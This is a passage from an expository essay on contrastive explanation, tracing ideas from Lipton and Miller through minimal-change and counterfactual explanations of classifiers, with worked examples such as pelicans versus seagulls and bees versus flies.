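Finally, there is usually more than one causal difference. Suppose we ask why the small bird with no pouch is a seagull while the large bird with a pouch is a pelican. Being small and having no pouch both helped to make the first bird a seagull, and the second bird lacks both features, so either one seems to meet the difference condition. But a pelican that only shrank or only lost its pouch would not be a seagull, so an answer that gives just one difference is incomplete. Differences can also work against each other,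 as when Johnson took steroids but Christie had trained harder. The condition doesn't determine whether an explanation of Johnson's win should include Christie's training.

### What a specific foil does

Even if the difference condition picks out the right causes, it doesn't explain why people name a foil instead of just asking "Why P?". Lipton starts from the idea that asking what made the difference between P and not-P means asking a *backward counterfactual*, which is how things would have been different earlier if P had not happened. Most counterfactuals run forward in time, and many of them are easy to judge. For example, if Johnson had never trained, he would not have won. It is harder to judge what would have been different beforehand if he had not won. He might have trained less, or one of the other runners might have been faster.

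Lewis had noticed this vagueness, and he usually resolved it by saying that the past would have been just the same. Lipton makes two objections. First, if the world is deterministic, the same past can lead to a different present only if the laws of nature are different, so if you had not seen Lipton's article, the laws of nature would have been different. Lewis accepted this consequence, but Lipton finds it incredible. Second, Lewis's rule for contrastive explanation works only if the past would have been different. If Lewis had gone to Oxford because he wanted to be with friends, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets. If everything had been the same until a last-minute miracle put him in Oxford, it is hard to see why his wish to be with friends would have been a cause of his being there while the Monash invitation would not.

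So Lipton allows the past to vary, and he thinks a foil limits this variation in two ways. The first, *focussing*, narrows the ways P could have failed to happen. Johnson could have lost to anyone, but once we ask why he won rather than Christie, we need only consider how things would have been if Christie had beaten him. Likewise, Lewis could have done countless things instead of going to Monash, and naming Oxford reduces them to one.

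The second is *fixing*, which holds constant whatever the fact and the foil have in common. India might have avoided a famine because there was no drought or because the government had stored enough food. When we ask why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the stores were empty in those years too, we hold the empty stores fixed, and the drought is what would have been different. When we ask why the famine was in India rather than in other countries with a drought, we hold the drought fixed, and the answer is the lack of stores. Lipton treats Jones as a stand-in for a Smith without paresis, so we hold fixed what the two men's pasts have in common and ask how Smith's past would have differed if he had stayed healthy. We can hold these similarities fixed without knowing what they are.

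Holding the shared history fixed also accounts for the case of the two invitations. Oxford invited Lewis too, so we keep the Monash invitation in place when we imagine him going to Oxford, and it can't be what made the difference. This method depends on a well-chosen foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Lipton's requirement that the fact and the foil share "a largely similar history", which makes their differences easy to see. If their histories have little in common, there is little to hold fixed, and the question stays almost as vague as it was without the foil.

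### "Sufficiency on the cheap"

Lipton compares contrastive explanations with those of Carl Hempel's *deductive-nomological model*, in which we explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and particular facts. Such an explanation shows why the event had to happen, which is often what we want to know. But these explanations are extremely hard to give outside simple systems, and Lipton uses Lewis's trip to Monash as an example.

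A contrastive explanation offers what he calls "sufficiency on the cheap". It holds fixed everything the fact and the foil share, so the difference between them is enough, given what they share, to produce one outcome instead of the other. We don't have to list the shared conditions or even know what they are.

Lipton says only that this gives us "a kind of" sufficient condition, and his own paresis example shows why the qualification is needed. Gijsbers points out that very few people who get syphilis go on to get paresis. If Jones had had syphilis too, he would probably still have escaped paresis. Smith's infection therefore meets the difference condition without being sufficient for his illness, even with everything the two men share held fixed. It does mean that Smith could get paresis and Jones could not. Gijsbers thinks that Smith's syphilis still explains his paresis. For readers who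 disagree, he suggests that explaining why Jones stayed healthy may be enough, as long as the answer leaves room for an explanation of why Smith did not.

Deducing an event from laws can also fail to answer a contrastive question. A typical deduction of why the mercury in a thermometer rose shows why it rose rather than fell, but probably not why it rose rather than breaking the glass, because the deduction assumes that the glass stayed whole.

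Lipton's most practical example is a car that is belching thick black smoke. The owner wants to fix it and asks why it is smoking. Even a complete deductive explanation may not help much. If the smoke had not occurred, at least one of the premises would have been false, but the owner can't work out which one from the deduction. Many of the causes it lists are also causes of the car's running normally, so removing one might stop the smoke only by disabling the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* leaves out those shared causes and is far more likely to identify the fault. The choice of foil also matters. "Because the engine is on" would be a good explanation of why the car is smoking rather than standing silent in the garage, but it wouldn't help a mechanic.

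## Miller's causal-model account and the move into explainable AI

Computer programs answered questions about rejected alternatives before philosophers had a theory of such questions. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised doctors on infectious diseases, applied if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists. A doctor could ask it in English, for example, why it had ruled out streptococcus.

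In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN answered a doctor who asked why it had not reached some conclusion. During a consultation, the program recorded which rules succeeded or failed and which clause made a rule fail. To answer the doctor, it found every rule that could have led to that conclusion and reported what had stopped each one. In their example, only one rule could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that rule applied only to round bacteria. If the doctor then asked why the organism wasn't round, MYCIN replied that the organism was definitely rod-shaped.

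This explains why the organism wasn't streptococcus, but it doesn't compare streptococcus with anything. MYCIN's leading candidate was E. coli, and the answer would have been the same if the leading candidate had been some other rod-shaped bacterium. The program also had trouble interpreting questions. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's history of this work, describes simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what the conversation had already covered. MYCIN couldn't interpret questions in the context of a dialogue, so users had to spell out each one in full.

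Alex Kean's *A characterization of contrastive explanations computation* (1998) brought Lipton's idea into the field. Kean worked on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Many hypotheses usually fit, and Kean proposed to choose among them by asking "Why P instead of Q?" in place of "Why P?". Miller reports that Kean defined two kinds of answer. One consists of the propositions that P requires but Q does not. The other follows Lipton's difference condition, so it also includes causes of Q that were absent. Miller's main complaints are that the model uses ordinary propositional logic, which cannot represent causes, and that it does not include a questioner. Kean's program infers what probably happened, whereas Miller wants a program that is given what happened and selects what to tell someone who doesn't know.

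Contrast became a common theme in explainable AI largely through Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in a journal in 2019. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He drew four lessons from this literature:

- people explain an event relative to a foil
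- they select one or two causes instead of giving them all
- they find causes more satisfying than probabilities
- they fit an explanation to what they think the listener believes

His 2021 paper calls the first of these perhaps the most important finding.

The foil is useful to a program because it shows which part of the decision the person hasn't understood. Miller gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels a picture as a crow. Someone who asks why it is a crow instead of a magpie has already recognised that it is a bird, so the explanation should mention that a magpie has white colouring and leave out the beak and feathers.

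Studies had found that users often ask "why not?" questions, and several programs could answer them. But *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes answering a contrastive question from giving a contrastive explanation, and most programs did only the first. A program that gives two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, leaves the user to find the difference between them. Miller therefore rejects reducing "Why P rather than Q?" to "Why P?" and "Why not Q?".

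The survey also makes the stronger claim that people ask *only* for contrastive explanations, but some of its sources disagree. Van Bouwel and Weber, for instance, hold that people ask plain questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something surprises them. But programs that explain differences would be useful even if only surprised users wanted them.

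### A classifier as a causal model

Miller's 2021 paper defines the difference condition formally, using the *structural causal models* of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In such a model, outside factors set the values of some variables, and equations determine the rest. A *situation* is a model together with one choice of the values set from outside. An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates whatever depends on that variable. Interventions give an exact meaning to phrases such as "if it had had two wings".

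Miller's main example is a program that classifies arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) by five features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program outputs "Unknown" for any combination that isn't in the table. The table is the equation for the output, and the animal's real type is the outside factor that determines its features.

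In nature, an animal's genes make it a bee and give it a stinger, so the stinger doesn't make it a bee. Inside the classifier, however, the stinger helps cause the output "Bee", because the program computes the output from it. A causal model can therefore describe a classifier that has learned only correlations.

The next step is to say what counts as a cause. Miller takes his definition from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). A set of variables with their actual values is an *actual cause* of an event if it meets three conditions:

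1. The variables have those values, and the event occurs.
2. Some other values for those variables would have prevented the event, with any other variables we choose held at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Each of the bee's five features is an actual cause of the output "Bee". If we change the number of legs from six to seven, for example, the output becomes "Unknown".

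Some causes have several parts. Miller imagines a second program that compares the classifier's output with a label a person has given the picture. The picture fails if the two conflict, but passes if it has no label or the output is "Unknown". An unlabelled picture of a seven-legged spider passes. It still passes if we add only the missing leg, because it has no label, or only the label "Beetle", because the output is "Unknown". It fails if we make both changes. So the seven legs and the missing label jointly form one actual cause of the pass, and each is a *partial cause*. Halpern notes that what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one by this definition.

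Miller uses "sufficient cause" for a set that meets the first two conditions but may contain unnecessary members. The name is misleading because a sufficient cause, unlike a "sufficient reason", doesn't have to guarantee the class. The bee's six legs count as a sufficient cause, for example, even though beetles and flies have six legs too. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) calls Miller's sufficient causes "weak actual causes", and *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) keeps the name but adopts a later definition of Halpern's.

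### Contrastive causes

Miller gives separate definitions for "counterfactual" questions, such as the one about the pelican, and "bi-factual" questions about two actual cases. (The preprint called them "alternative" and "congruent" questions.)

For a counterfactual question, a *contrastive cause* of P rather than Q is a pair. It consists of some variables X with their actual values x, and the same variables with other values y. Miller sets five conditions, which in words are roughly:

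1. X = x is a partial cause of P.
2. Q is false.
3. There is some intervention after which X = y would be a partial cause of Q.
4. No variable has the same value in x and in y.
5. X is maximal, which means that no larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

Together, the first, third and fourth restate Lipton's difference condition. Lipton had left open which absent event corresponds to the cause. Here it is the same variable having a different value.

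Why is the animal a bee rather than a fly? Its six legs, five eyes and compound eyes are causes of "Bee", but a fly would have them too, so the fourth condition excludes them. Two contrastive causes remain: the animal has a stinger where a fly has none, and it has four wings where a fly has two.

In this example the answer depends on the foil, as Lipton wanted:

| Why a bee rather than... | Features in the answer |
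|---|---|
| a fly? | stinger, wings |
| a beetle? | stinger, wings, eyes |
| a spider? | all five |

The only sufficient reason for "Bee" also contains all five features, because changing any one of them changes the output. Naming the fly as the foil therefore shortens the answer from five features to two, but naming the spider doesn't shorten it. This fits Lipton's remark that contrastive questions work best when the fact and the foil have a lot in common.

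The maximality condition is meant to stop an answer from leaving out relevant differences, but it doesn't do so here. Miller lists the stinger and the wings as two separate contrastive causes, as his definition requires. Each is an actual cause of "Bee" by itself, so the two together aren't part of any single actual cause, and the first condition rules out combining them. An answer that gives only one is therefore a complete contrastive cause.

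Yet neither change alone would make the animal a fly. The table has no animal with four wings and no stinger, and none with two wings and a stinger, so the program would output "Unknown" for both. Miller says that if we know only the number of wings, we can still answer perfectly well that the animal is a bee rather than a fly because it has four wings instead of two. That answer shows why the animal can't be a fly, but someone could easily take it to mean that the animal would have been a fly if it had two wings.

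### What happens when the foil's values are imposed

Miller proves that Q becomes true and P becomes false if we give the foil values to the variables in all the contrastive causes of P rather than Q. If some of the causes conflict, we use as many as are consistent with each other. For the bee, this means removing the stinger and reducing the wings to two, which gives exactly the table's description of a fly.

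Miller doesn't think anyone can prove that a definition of contrastive cause is correct, so he offers the theorem as evidence that his definition behaves as it should. The theorem matches a requirement from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, who held that if a factor explains why one object has a property that others lack, adding that factor to the others should give them the property too. A cigarette dropped in the hay explains why one barn burned down and others didn't, because a cigarette would have burned down the others too. Oxygen fails this test, because the other barns have oxygen and didn't burn.

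The theorem holds for the arthropods because every feature of the bee is a cause of the output "Bee". It doesn't hold for the pelican, whose pouch is the only feature that causes the output "pelican". If we count only features as causes, as Miller does in this example, the only contrastive cause of "pelican" rather than "seagull" is that the bird has a pouch where a seagull has none. But removing the pouch leaves a large bird that belongs to neither class, so the fact becomes false without the foil becoming true.

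The error is in the step of Miller's proof where he argues that if the foil needs some further change, the variable that has to change must already belong to a contrastive cause. He checks this against the third, fourth and fifth conditions but not the first, which requires the variable's actual value to be a partial cause of the fact, and the bird's large size is not.

Miller also allows a version of the definition based on sufficient causes, which may contain unnecessary members. The answer can then include the size, because the pouch and the size together count as a sufficient cause of "pelican". But it can also include other features for the same reason, and the maximality condition requires as many of them as possible. One kind of seagull differs from our bird in all five features, so the only maximal answer contains all five, including the white body and webbed feet that our bird shares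 with many seagulls. Miller informally describes a contrastive cause in terms of the *minimum* number of changes that would make the foil true. Our bird needs two changes, to the pouch and the size, but neither version of the definition gives those two features as the answer.

Another of Miller's theorems comes closer. It uses Lipton's idea that a contrastive question presupposes "P or Q": if we assume that exactly one of the two is true, the actual causes of P involve the same variables as the contrastive causes. If we take this assumption to mean that a bird can't belong to neither class, we can't remove the pouch from a large bird without also making it small, so the pouch and the size together form the actual cause of "pelican". Someone who expected a seagull probably wants this answer, but it isn't the contrastive cause under the original definition, so the bird is an exception to this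 theorem too.

In a bi-factual question, both cases are real. For a picture of a bee and a picture of a fly, the answer again cites the stinger and the wings. The two cases may also involve different programs, as when someone asks why an updated classifier gives a new output for an old picture. The answer can then cite a change in the equations.

### From causes to explanations

In Halpern and Pearl's account, an explanation is a fact that the questioner doesn't yet know and that would be a cause of the event if it were true. They represent the questioner's knowledge as the set of situations the questioner thinks possible. Miller adapts this to contrastive causes, again using the version based on sufficient causes. The questioner must already accept that P is true and Q is false. The pair must be a contrastive cause in every situation where X = x that the questioner thinks possible. It must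 also contain nothing unnecessary and tell the questioner something new.

Suppose the program outputs "Unknown" for a picture of a seven-legged spider. A person who knows the table, and can see everything in the picture except the legs, asks why the output is "Unknown" rather than "Spider". They can work out that the animal doesn't have eight legs, but not how many it has. "It has seven legs, and a spider needs eight" is therefore an explanation for them, though it wouldn't be for someone who had already counted the legs.

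Oddly, this requirement means there is no explanation of why the animal is a bee rather than a fly for anyone who knows the table and accepts that the output is "Bee". They can already work out all five features, because only one row of the table gives that output. Miller accepts a similar result for a planning program. He concludes that a user who asks why the program chose one action rather than another doesn't need an explanation if they know enough to infer that a precondition of the second action wasn't met. But people don't always draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, so someone who knows the table may still find it helpful to have the stinger pointed out.

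Most people who use a classifier don't know its rules. In Miller's more general definition, the person may also be unsure about the equations. Under this definition, the planning example does have an explanation if the user didn't know that the second action had that precondition. A person who has never seen the arthropod table can likewise learn from the answer that flies have two wings and no stinger. This definition fits the usual situation in explainable AI much better, although the program needs some information about which rules the person already knows.

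### What the account takes for granted

Miller assumes that the explainer has complete knowledge of the causal model. This assumption is easy to meet with a table of five features, but many image classifiers compute their output from pixels and contain no variable for the number of legs. In an imaginary conversation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a user asks why the program thought the animal had eight legs instead of six. The program replies that it counted them and highlights them on the picture. The table can't supply that answer because the number of legs is one of its inputs.

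One alternative is to treat parts of the image as the possible causes. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) applies the definition of actual cause to image classifiers in this way. Its explanations are sets of pixels, and they can be large. In one example, what the paper calls a "1-complete" explanation covered 82% of the image.

For a simple classifier, however, the causal model may add little. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that we don't need much causal modelling to find a change to an input that alters a prediction. We need causal knowledge when we advise a person on how to get a different result, because changing one feature in real life may change others. In the arthropod model no feature depends on any other, so an intervention means running the program again on an altered description.

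Miller also assumes that the fact and the foil are incompatible. He thinks we can rephrase any sensible question about compatible ones to fit this assumption. Suppose that x and y are both 4, and someone asks why x is 4 rather than y being 5. According to Miller, they want to know why x and y are both 4, rather than x being 4 and y being 5. The new foil combines the original fact with the original foil. Applied to Lipton's prize, the question becomes why Jane won alone rather than sharing the prize with Frank. Geibinger and colleagues would ask instead why Jane won without Frank, rather than Frank without Jane. The answers could easily differ, since a rule against shared prizes would answer the first question but not the second.

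Finally, the foil has to be possible in the model, because the third condition requires some intervention that would bring it about. In the survey's imaginary conversation, the user objects that an octopus has eight legs too, and asks why the program didn't classify the picture as an octopus. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods. No change to the animal's features would produce the output "Octopus", so there is no contrastive cause to give. Miller thinks an explainer should tell the person in such cases that the foil is impossible.

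## Answering with the smallest change that would alter the classification

Much of the work on classifiers starts from Miller's informal idea of the fewest changes that would make the foil true. The explanation answers "Why P rather than Q?" by stating what would have to be different about this instance for the classifier to give another output.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued for such answers while discussing European data-protection law. In their example, a bank refuses someone a loan because her annual income is £30,000, and would have offered it if her income had been £45,000. They think such an explanation can help her understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. If she earns £46,000, for instance, she can see that the bank has the wrong figure. Anyone with access to the classifier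 can also check the explanation by submitting the same application with the higher income. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works, and the details would probably mean little to her if the model is a neural network with millions of parameters.

### Defining a minimal change

The logical definition comes from Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. Let S be the set of an instance's feature values and P the class that the classifier gives it. A *minimal change* is a set C of values from S such that

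S \ C ⊭ P,

and no smaller part of C has this property. Here S \ C is what remains of the description after we delete the values in C. If the remaining values don't guarantee P, some other values for the deleted features would give a different class. And since no smaller set is enough, every feature in C has to change.

The only minimal change to the pelican's description is deleting the pouch. The remaining features (large, white body, webbed feet, no grey wing) don't guarantee a pelican, while the pouch guarantees one whatever else we delete.

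Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, reach the same sets by another route and call them *necessary reasons*. They begin with the *complete reason* for a decision, which is the weakest condition that guarantees the class and mentions only feature values the instance has. Take the small seagull from earlier, which has no pouch, a white body, webbed feet and a grey wing. Its complete reason is

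¬pouch ∧ small ∧ (white ∨ grey) ∧ (webbed ∨ grey).

This is rule 2 with its last part rewritten. All four parts have to be true, so making any one false breaks the reason. The seagull therefore has four minimal changes: to its lack of a pouch, to its size, to its body colour and wing together, and to its feet and wing together. Each set of values is necessary in the sense that the bird must keep at least one value in the set to remain a seagull for the same reason.

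A yes-or-no feature can be changed in only one way. When features have more than two values, a minimal change identifies which features to alter but not their new values, and some alterations may not change the class. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives the example of Lara, whom a classifier diagnoses with a disease. She has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. One minimal change is to alter her weight and blood type, but only three of the six ways to alter both reverse the diagnosis. Being underweight with type O blood would reverse it, but being underweight with type AB would not. Darwiche therefore also describes a more general kind of necessary reason, which specifies the new values so that every alteration it allows will reverse the decision.

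### How minimal changes relate to sufficient reasons

Sufficient reasons tell us what keeps an instance in its class, and minimal changes tell us what would take it out. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that we can work out either kind from the other. Each minimal change is a minimal set that shares at least one value with every sufficient reason, and each sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one value with every minimal change. (The mathematical term is a *minimal hitting set*.) The small seagull has two sufficient reasons, and each of its minimal changes shares a value with both:

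| Minimal change | Shared with {no pouch, small, grey wing} | Shared with {no pouch, small, white, webbed} |
|---|---|---|
| no pouch | no pouch | no pouch |
| small | small | small |
| white, grey wing | grey wing | white |
| webbed, grey wing | grey wing | webbed |

To change the class, we must alter at least one value in every sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still guarantee the original class. Conversely, a set of values that guarantees the class must include at least one value from every minimal change. Otherwise, we could make that change without altering the set, and the class would be different. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces this duality to earlier research on diagnosing system faults and notes that programs use it to list all the explanations of a decision.

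It follows that changing one feature is enough to alter the classification exactly when that feature belongs to every sufficient reason. This can help people contest a decision. Darwiche and Ji describe Luna, who applies to an academic programme. She has passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich town, and has applied before. The classifier admits her, and all four sufficient reasons for the decision include her rich hometown. It would reject her if she came from a poorer town and nothing else changed, so its decision is biased.

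Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient reason and every minimal change for thousands of instances from six datasets. The average number of minimal changes per instance ranged from 2 in a lending dataset to about 67 in German credit data. Minimal changes averaged between 1.4 and 3.6 features, depending on the dataset, and sufficient reasons tended to be larger. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer minimal changes because they are shorter, but their experiments did not measure people's understanding.

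### A named foil needs a targeted change

Removing the pouch is the only minimal change that would stop the bird from being classified as a pelican, but it would still be too large to be classified as a seagull. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their basic definition answers "Why P rather than not-P?" A question that names a foil, Q, needs a *targeted* version, which is a minimal set of features whose values we can change so that the classifier outputs Q.

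Darwiche and Ji find targeted changes by treating all the classes other than the foil as a single class. So we ask why the bird is not a seagull, instead of why it is a pelican. There are two sufficient reasons, its pouch and its large size, since either one rules out a seagull whatever the other features are. A change that makes the bird a seagull has to alter both. Doing so is also enough, because the bird already has a white body and webbed feet. If the foil is a cormorant, with no pouch, a dark body and webbed feet, the answer is different:

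| Question | Sufficient reasons | Minimal change |
|---|---|---|
| Why is it a pelican? | pouch | pouch |
| Why is it not a seagull? | pouch; large size | pouch and size |
| Why is it not a cormorant? | pouch; white body | pouch and body colour |

This makes the answer depend on the foil, as Lipton wanted, and it gives the two features that Miller's definition should have given for the seagull. It also improves on Miller's treatment of the bee, where the stinger and the wings were separate causes. The basic version gives five minimal changes, one for each feature, while the version targeted at "Fly" gives one change, removing the stinger and reducing the wings to two.

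Ignatiev and colleagues point out that their duality theorem doesn't apply to targeted changes. For example, the pelican's only sufficient reason is its pouch, but its size would also have to change for it to be classified as a seagull. Darwiche and Ji recover the duality by using the sufficient reasons for "not a seagull". But their calculation doesn't use the fact, "pelican", so the answer would be the same if rule 1 classified the bird as a stork.

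When the fact and the foil are incompatible, it is enough to look for the smallest change that makes the foil true. If a bird could be both a pelican and a seagull, shrinking a pelican could make it a seagull while leaving it a pelican, so the target would have to be "seagull and not pelican".

Ignatiev and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding one targeted change. We start by letting every feature vary, then go through the features one at a time, fixing each at its actual value if the classifier could still output the foil. For the pelican, we can fix the white body, the webbed feet and the absence of a grey wing. We can't fix the large size, and we can't fix the pouch because no seagull has one, so the answer is size and pouch.

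How long it takes to find minimal changes depends on the type of classifier. A *decision tree* applies a series of tests to an instance until it reaches an endpoint, which gives the class. Darwiche and Ji prove that an instance has at most as many minimal changes as the tree has endpoints for other classes. If the change is targeted, only the endpoints for the foil count. Their algorithm finds all the shortest minimal changes in time at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of these endpoints. Short sufficient reasons are much harder to find. Even for a decision tree, deciding whether one exists below a given length is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

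### Searching for the nearest alternative

Someone whose loan application failed needs to know how much more income would have been enough, as well as that income was the problem. Wachter and colleagues therefore search for a complete alternative instance. Given an instance x and a desired output y′, they look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f is the classifier's numerical output. The first term penalises an alternative whose output differs from y′, and the second penalises its distance from the original instance. The program solves the problem with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. One suggested distance d is the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data. This tends to leave most features unchanged.

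If all the features are yes-or-no and the distance is the number of features that differ, the nearest alternatives correspond exactly to the shortest minimal changes. For the small seagull, these are giving it a pouch and making it large. The two changes involving its wing are also minimal, since neither contains an unnecessary feature, but they aren't the shortest. Geibinger and colleagues prove that one of their definitions of paired reasons includes the shortest minimal changes as a special case.

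The choice of distance matters a great deal when features are numerical. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the first-year grades of law students from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to change for each student to have an average predicted grade. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, and the network predicted below-average grades. Three measures of distance gave these alternatives:

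| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The first alternative requires a grade average far outside the usual range. The search gave even stranger results, such as a race of −0.3 for this student, before Wachter and colleagues restricted race to the two values in the data, 0 for white and 1 for Black.

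All three alternatives change the student's race, which is evidence that the prediction depended on it. Wachter and colleagues warn that an alternative leaving race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the decision depends on.

### Pertinent positives and negatives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrowed two terms from medicine. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, a doctor will probably diagnose flu rather than pneumonia. Symptoms whose presence supports the diagnosis are *pertinent positives*, and symptoms whose absence supports it are *pertinent negatives*.

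Their method looks for both in the input to a neural network. To find a pertinent negative for an image x₀, it looks for a small addition δ that would change the class, by minimising

c·f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂².

The first term shrinks as another class's score rises relative to the original class's, until the other class leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms keep the addition small and confine it to a few pixels. The last term uses an *autoencoder* (AE), a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. An autoencoder tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so this term penalises additions that make the image look unlike real data. The numbers c, β and γ control the relative weights of the terms.

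In one example, the network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the digit into a 5, so its absence helps explain the classification. For the pertinent positive, the method looks for a small part of the image that the network would still classify as a 3 on a blank background. This requirement is weaker than the one for a sufficient reason, which must guarantee the class whatever the rest of the image contains.

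Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the method on a network that rated invoices as low, medium or high risk. Experts reviewed 45 of the explanations and accepted the pertinent negatives in 94.7% of cases.

The method has two limitations in answering "Why P rather than Q?". First, the person asking doesn't choose the foil, because the method uses whichever class is nearest. For one medium-risk invoice, it found a pertinent negative that would have made the risk high, since this took a smaller change than making it low. That doesn't help someone who wants to know why the invoice wasn't low-risk. Second, pertinent negatives can only be additions. Our pelican has none, because the features it lacks are small size and a grey wing, and adding them would not stop it from being a pelican.

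### Letting the user set the conditions

Many later methods let users control which changes the program considers. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) compare their program of the same name with sixteen others and find that ten of those let users impose constraints. REASONX works on a decision tree, which may be the classifier itself or an imitation of a more complicated classifier. The user describes the actual instance, adds a hypothetical one and names its class, which serves as the foil. The user can then require, for example, that the two instances have the same birthplace, or that the hypothetical person be no younger than the real one. REASONX reports which hypothetical instances meet the conditions and can find the one nearest to the actual instance.

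One demonstration of REASONX uses an instance with two numerical features, whose values are 1100 and 661. If the second feature is held fixed, the instance moves to the other class when the first is above 466 and at most 1004. If the first feature is held fixed, REASONX returns "No answer", which means that no change to the second feature alone would change the class.

State and colleagues also show how minimal changes can go out of date. They split an income dataset in half and trained a decision tree on each half to predict who earns more than $50,000. For a 61-year-old man, the nearest alternative under the first tree had capital gains of 5,095.51, just above that tree's threshold of 5,095.5. The second tree's threshold was 5,119, so the same change would not have worked. Nearest alternatives are especially vulnerable to this problem because they barely cross the boundary between classes.

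Categorical or integer features make finding the nearest alternative NP-hard. REASONX therefore picks one set of values for these features, even if others would be equally good. When its tree approximates another classifier, the answer may also be wrong about that classifier. The program can estimate this risk by sampling 10,000 points that fit its answer and checking how the original classifier labels them.

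### Too many changes, and impossible ones

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that one can always give arbitrarily many counterfactual examples, and ask what makes one better than another. The problem arises even with our two short rules. Suppose the pelican had a dark body. To become a seagull, it would have to lose its pouch, shrink, and gain either a white body or a grey wing. Both options are equally small changes. Ignatiev and colleagues' procedure would choose between them based on whether it checked the body or the wing first, and that order has nothing to do with why the bird isn't a seagull.

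Sufficient reasons have the same problem. Because of the duality, a complete list of minimal changes contains the same information as a complete list of sufficient reasons. In the German credit data the two lists were similarly long, averaging about 67 and 59 entries, and few people would read either. Naming a foil can shorten the list, as it does for the bee, though the dark pelican still has two answers. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied alternatives, chosen partly by which features those people can change.

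That is sensible advice for someone who wants a different result next time, but it can hinder someone who wants to contest a decision. The law student can't act on learning that she would have had a better prediction if she were white. If we hold race fixed, the program will look for a change she might achieve, such as a higher exam score. But its answer won't show that the network predicted a worse result because of her race, which is what she would most need to know to challenge the prediction. So the right constraints depend on what she wants to do with the answer.

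The same is true of the requirement that alternatives resemble real data. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For a real 6, they found many single pixels that would each reverse the output if changed, including some at the edge. A real digit with a stray grey pixel at its edge is unusual, so a method that required realistic images might have rejected these changes. Yet they revealed a flaw in the classifier, which had learned to treat grey edge pixels as a sign of a fake because the fakes often had a few.

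Requiring a change to be realistic can also make it larger than necessary to alter the classification. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the autoencoder, the line that turned a 4 into a 9 became much more pronounced. The explanation was easier to see, but a fainter line had already been enough to change the class.

Even when there is only one minimal change and it is realistic, it leaves out the features that stay the same. Someone who is told that the pelican would have been a seagull if it were small and had no pouch doesn't learn that its white body and webbed feet would also have counted towards that classification. They might wrongly expect the same change to work on a dark pelican. Adding the reason the bird is a pelican wouldn't help, because that reason is only its pouch. Mahmood and colleagues argue that separate answers to "Why P?" and "Why not Q?" fail to show the difference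 between P and Q, partly because the two answers may have no features in common. They and Geibinger and colleagues therefore choose the two answers together.

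## Answering with a pair of reasons that share as much as possible

Geibinger and colleagues require an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" to include a reason for P and a reason for Q. For the pelican, the first reason must be true of the bird and guarantee that it is a pelican and not a seagull. The second must describe a possible bird that would have been a seagull and not a pelican. A program chooses the two reasons together and lists what they share separately from how they differ. This design was partly inspired by Lipton's difference condition, and the reason for the foil takes the place of the missing cause in that condition.

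### The three parts of an answer

An answer consists of three formulas. The formula θ (theta) contains what is specific to the fact, θ′ contains what is specific to the foil, and χ (chi) is the context they share. The full reason for the fact is θ ∧ χ, and the full reason for the foil is θ′ ∧ χ.

Miller's arthropods suit this format well. In his table, an animal needs five particular feature values to be a bee and five to be a fly, and three of those values are the same. So the answer to "Why a bee rather than a fly?" is

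θ = a stinger and four wings

θ′ = no stinger and two wings

χ = six legs, five eyes and compound eyes.

The smallest change targeted at "Fly" involves the same differences but leaves out the legs and eyes, which an animal also needs to be a fly. The triple includes both the differences and the shared features that make them matter.

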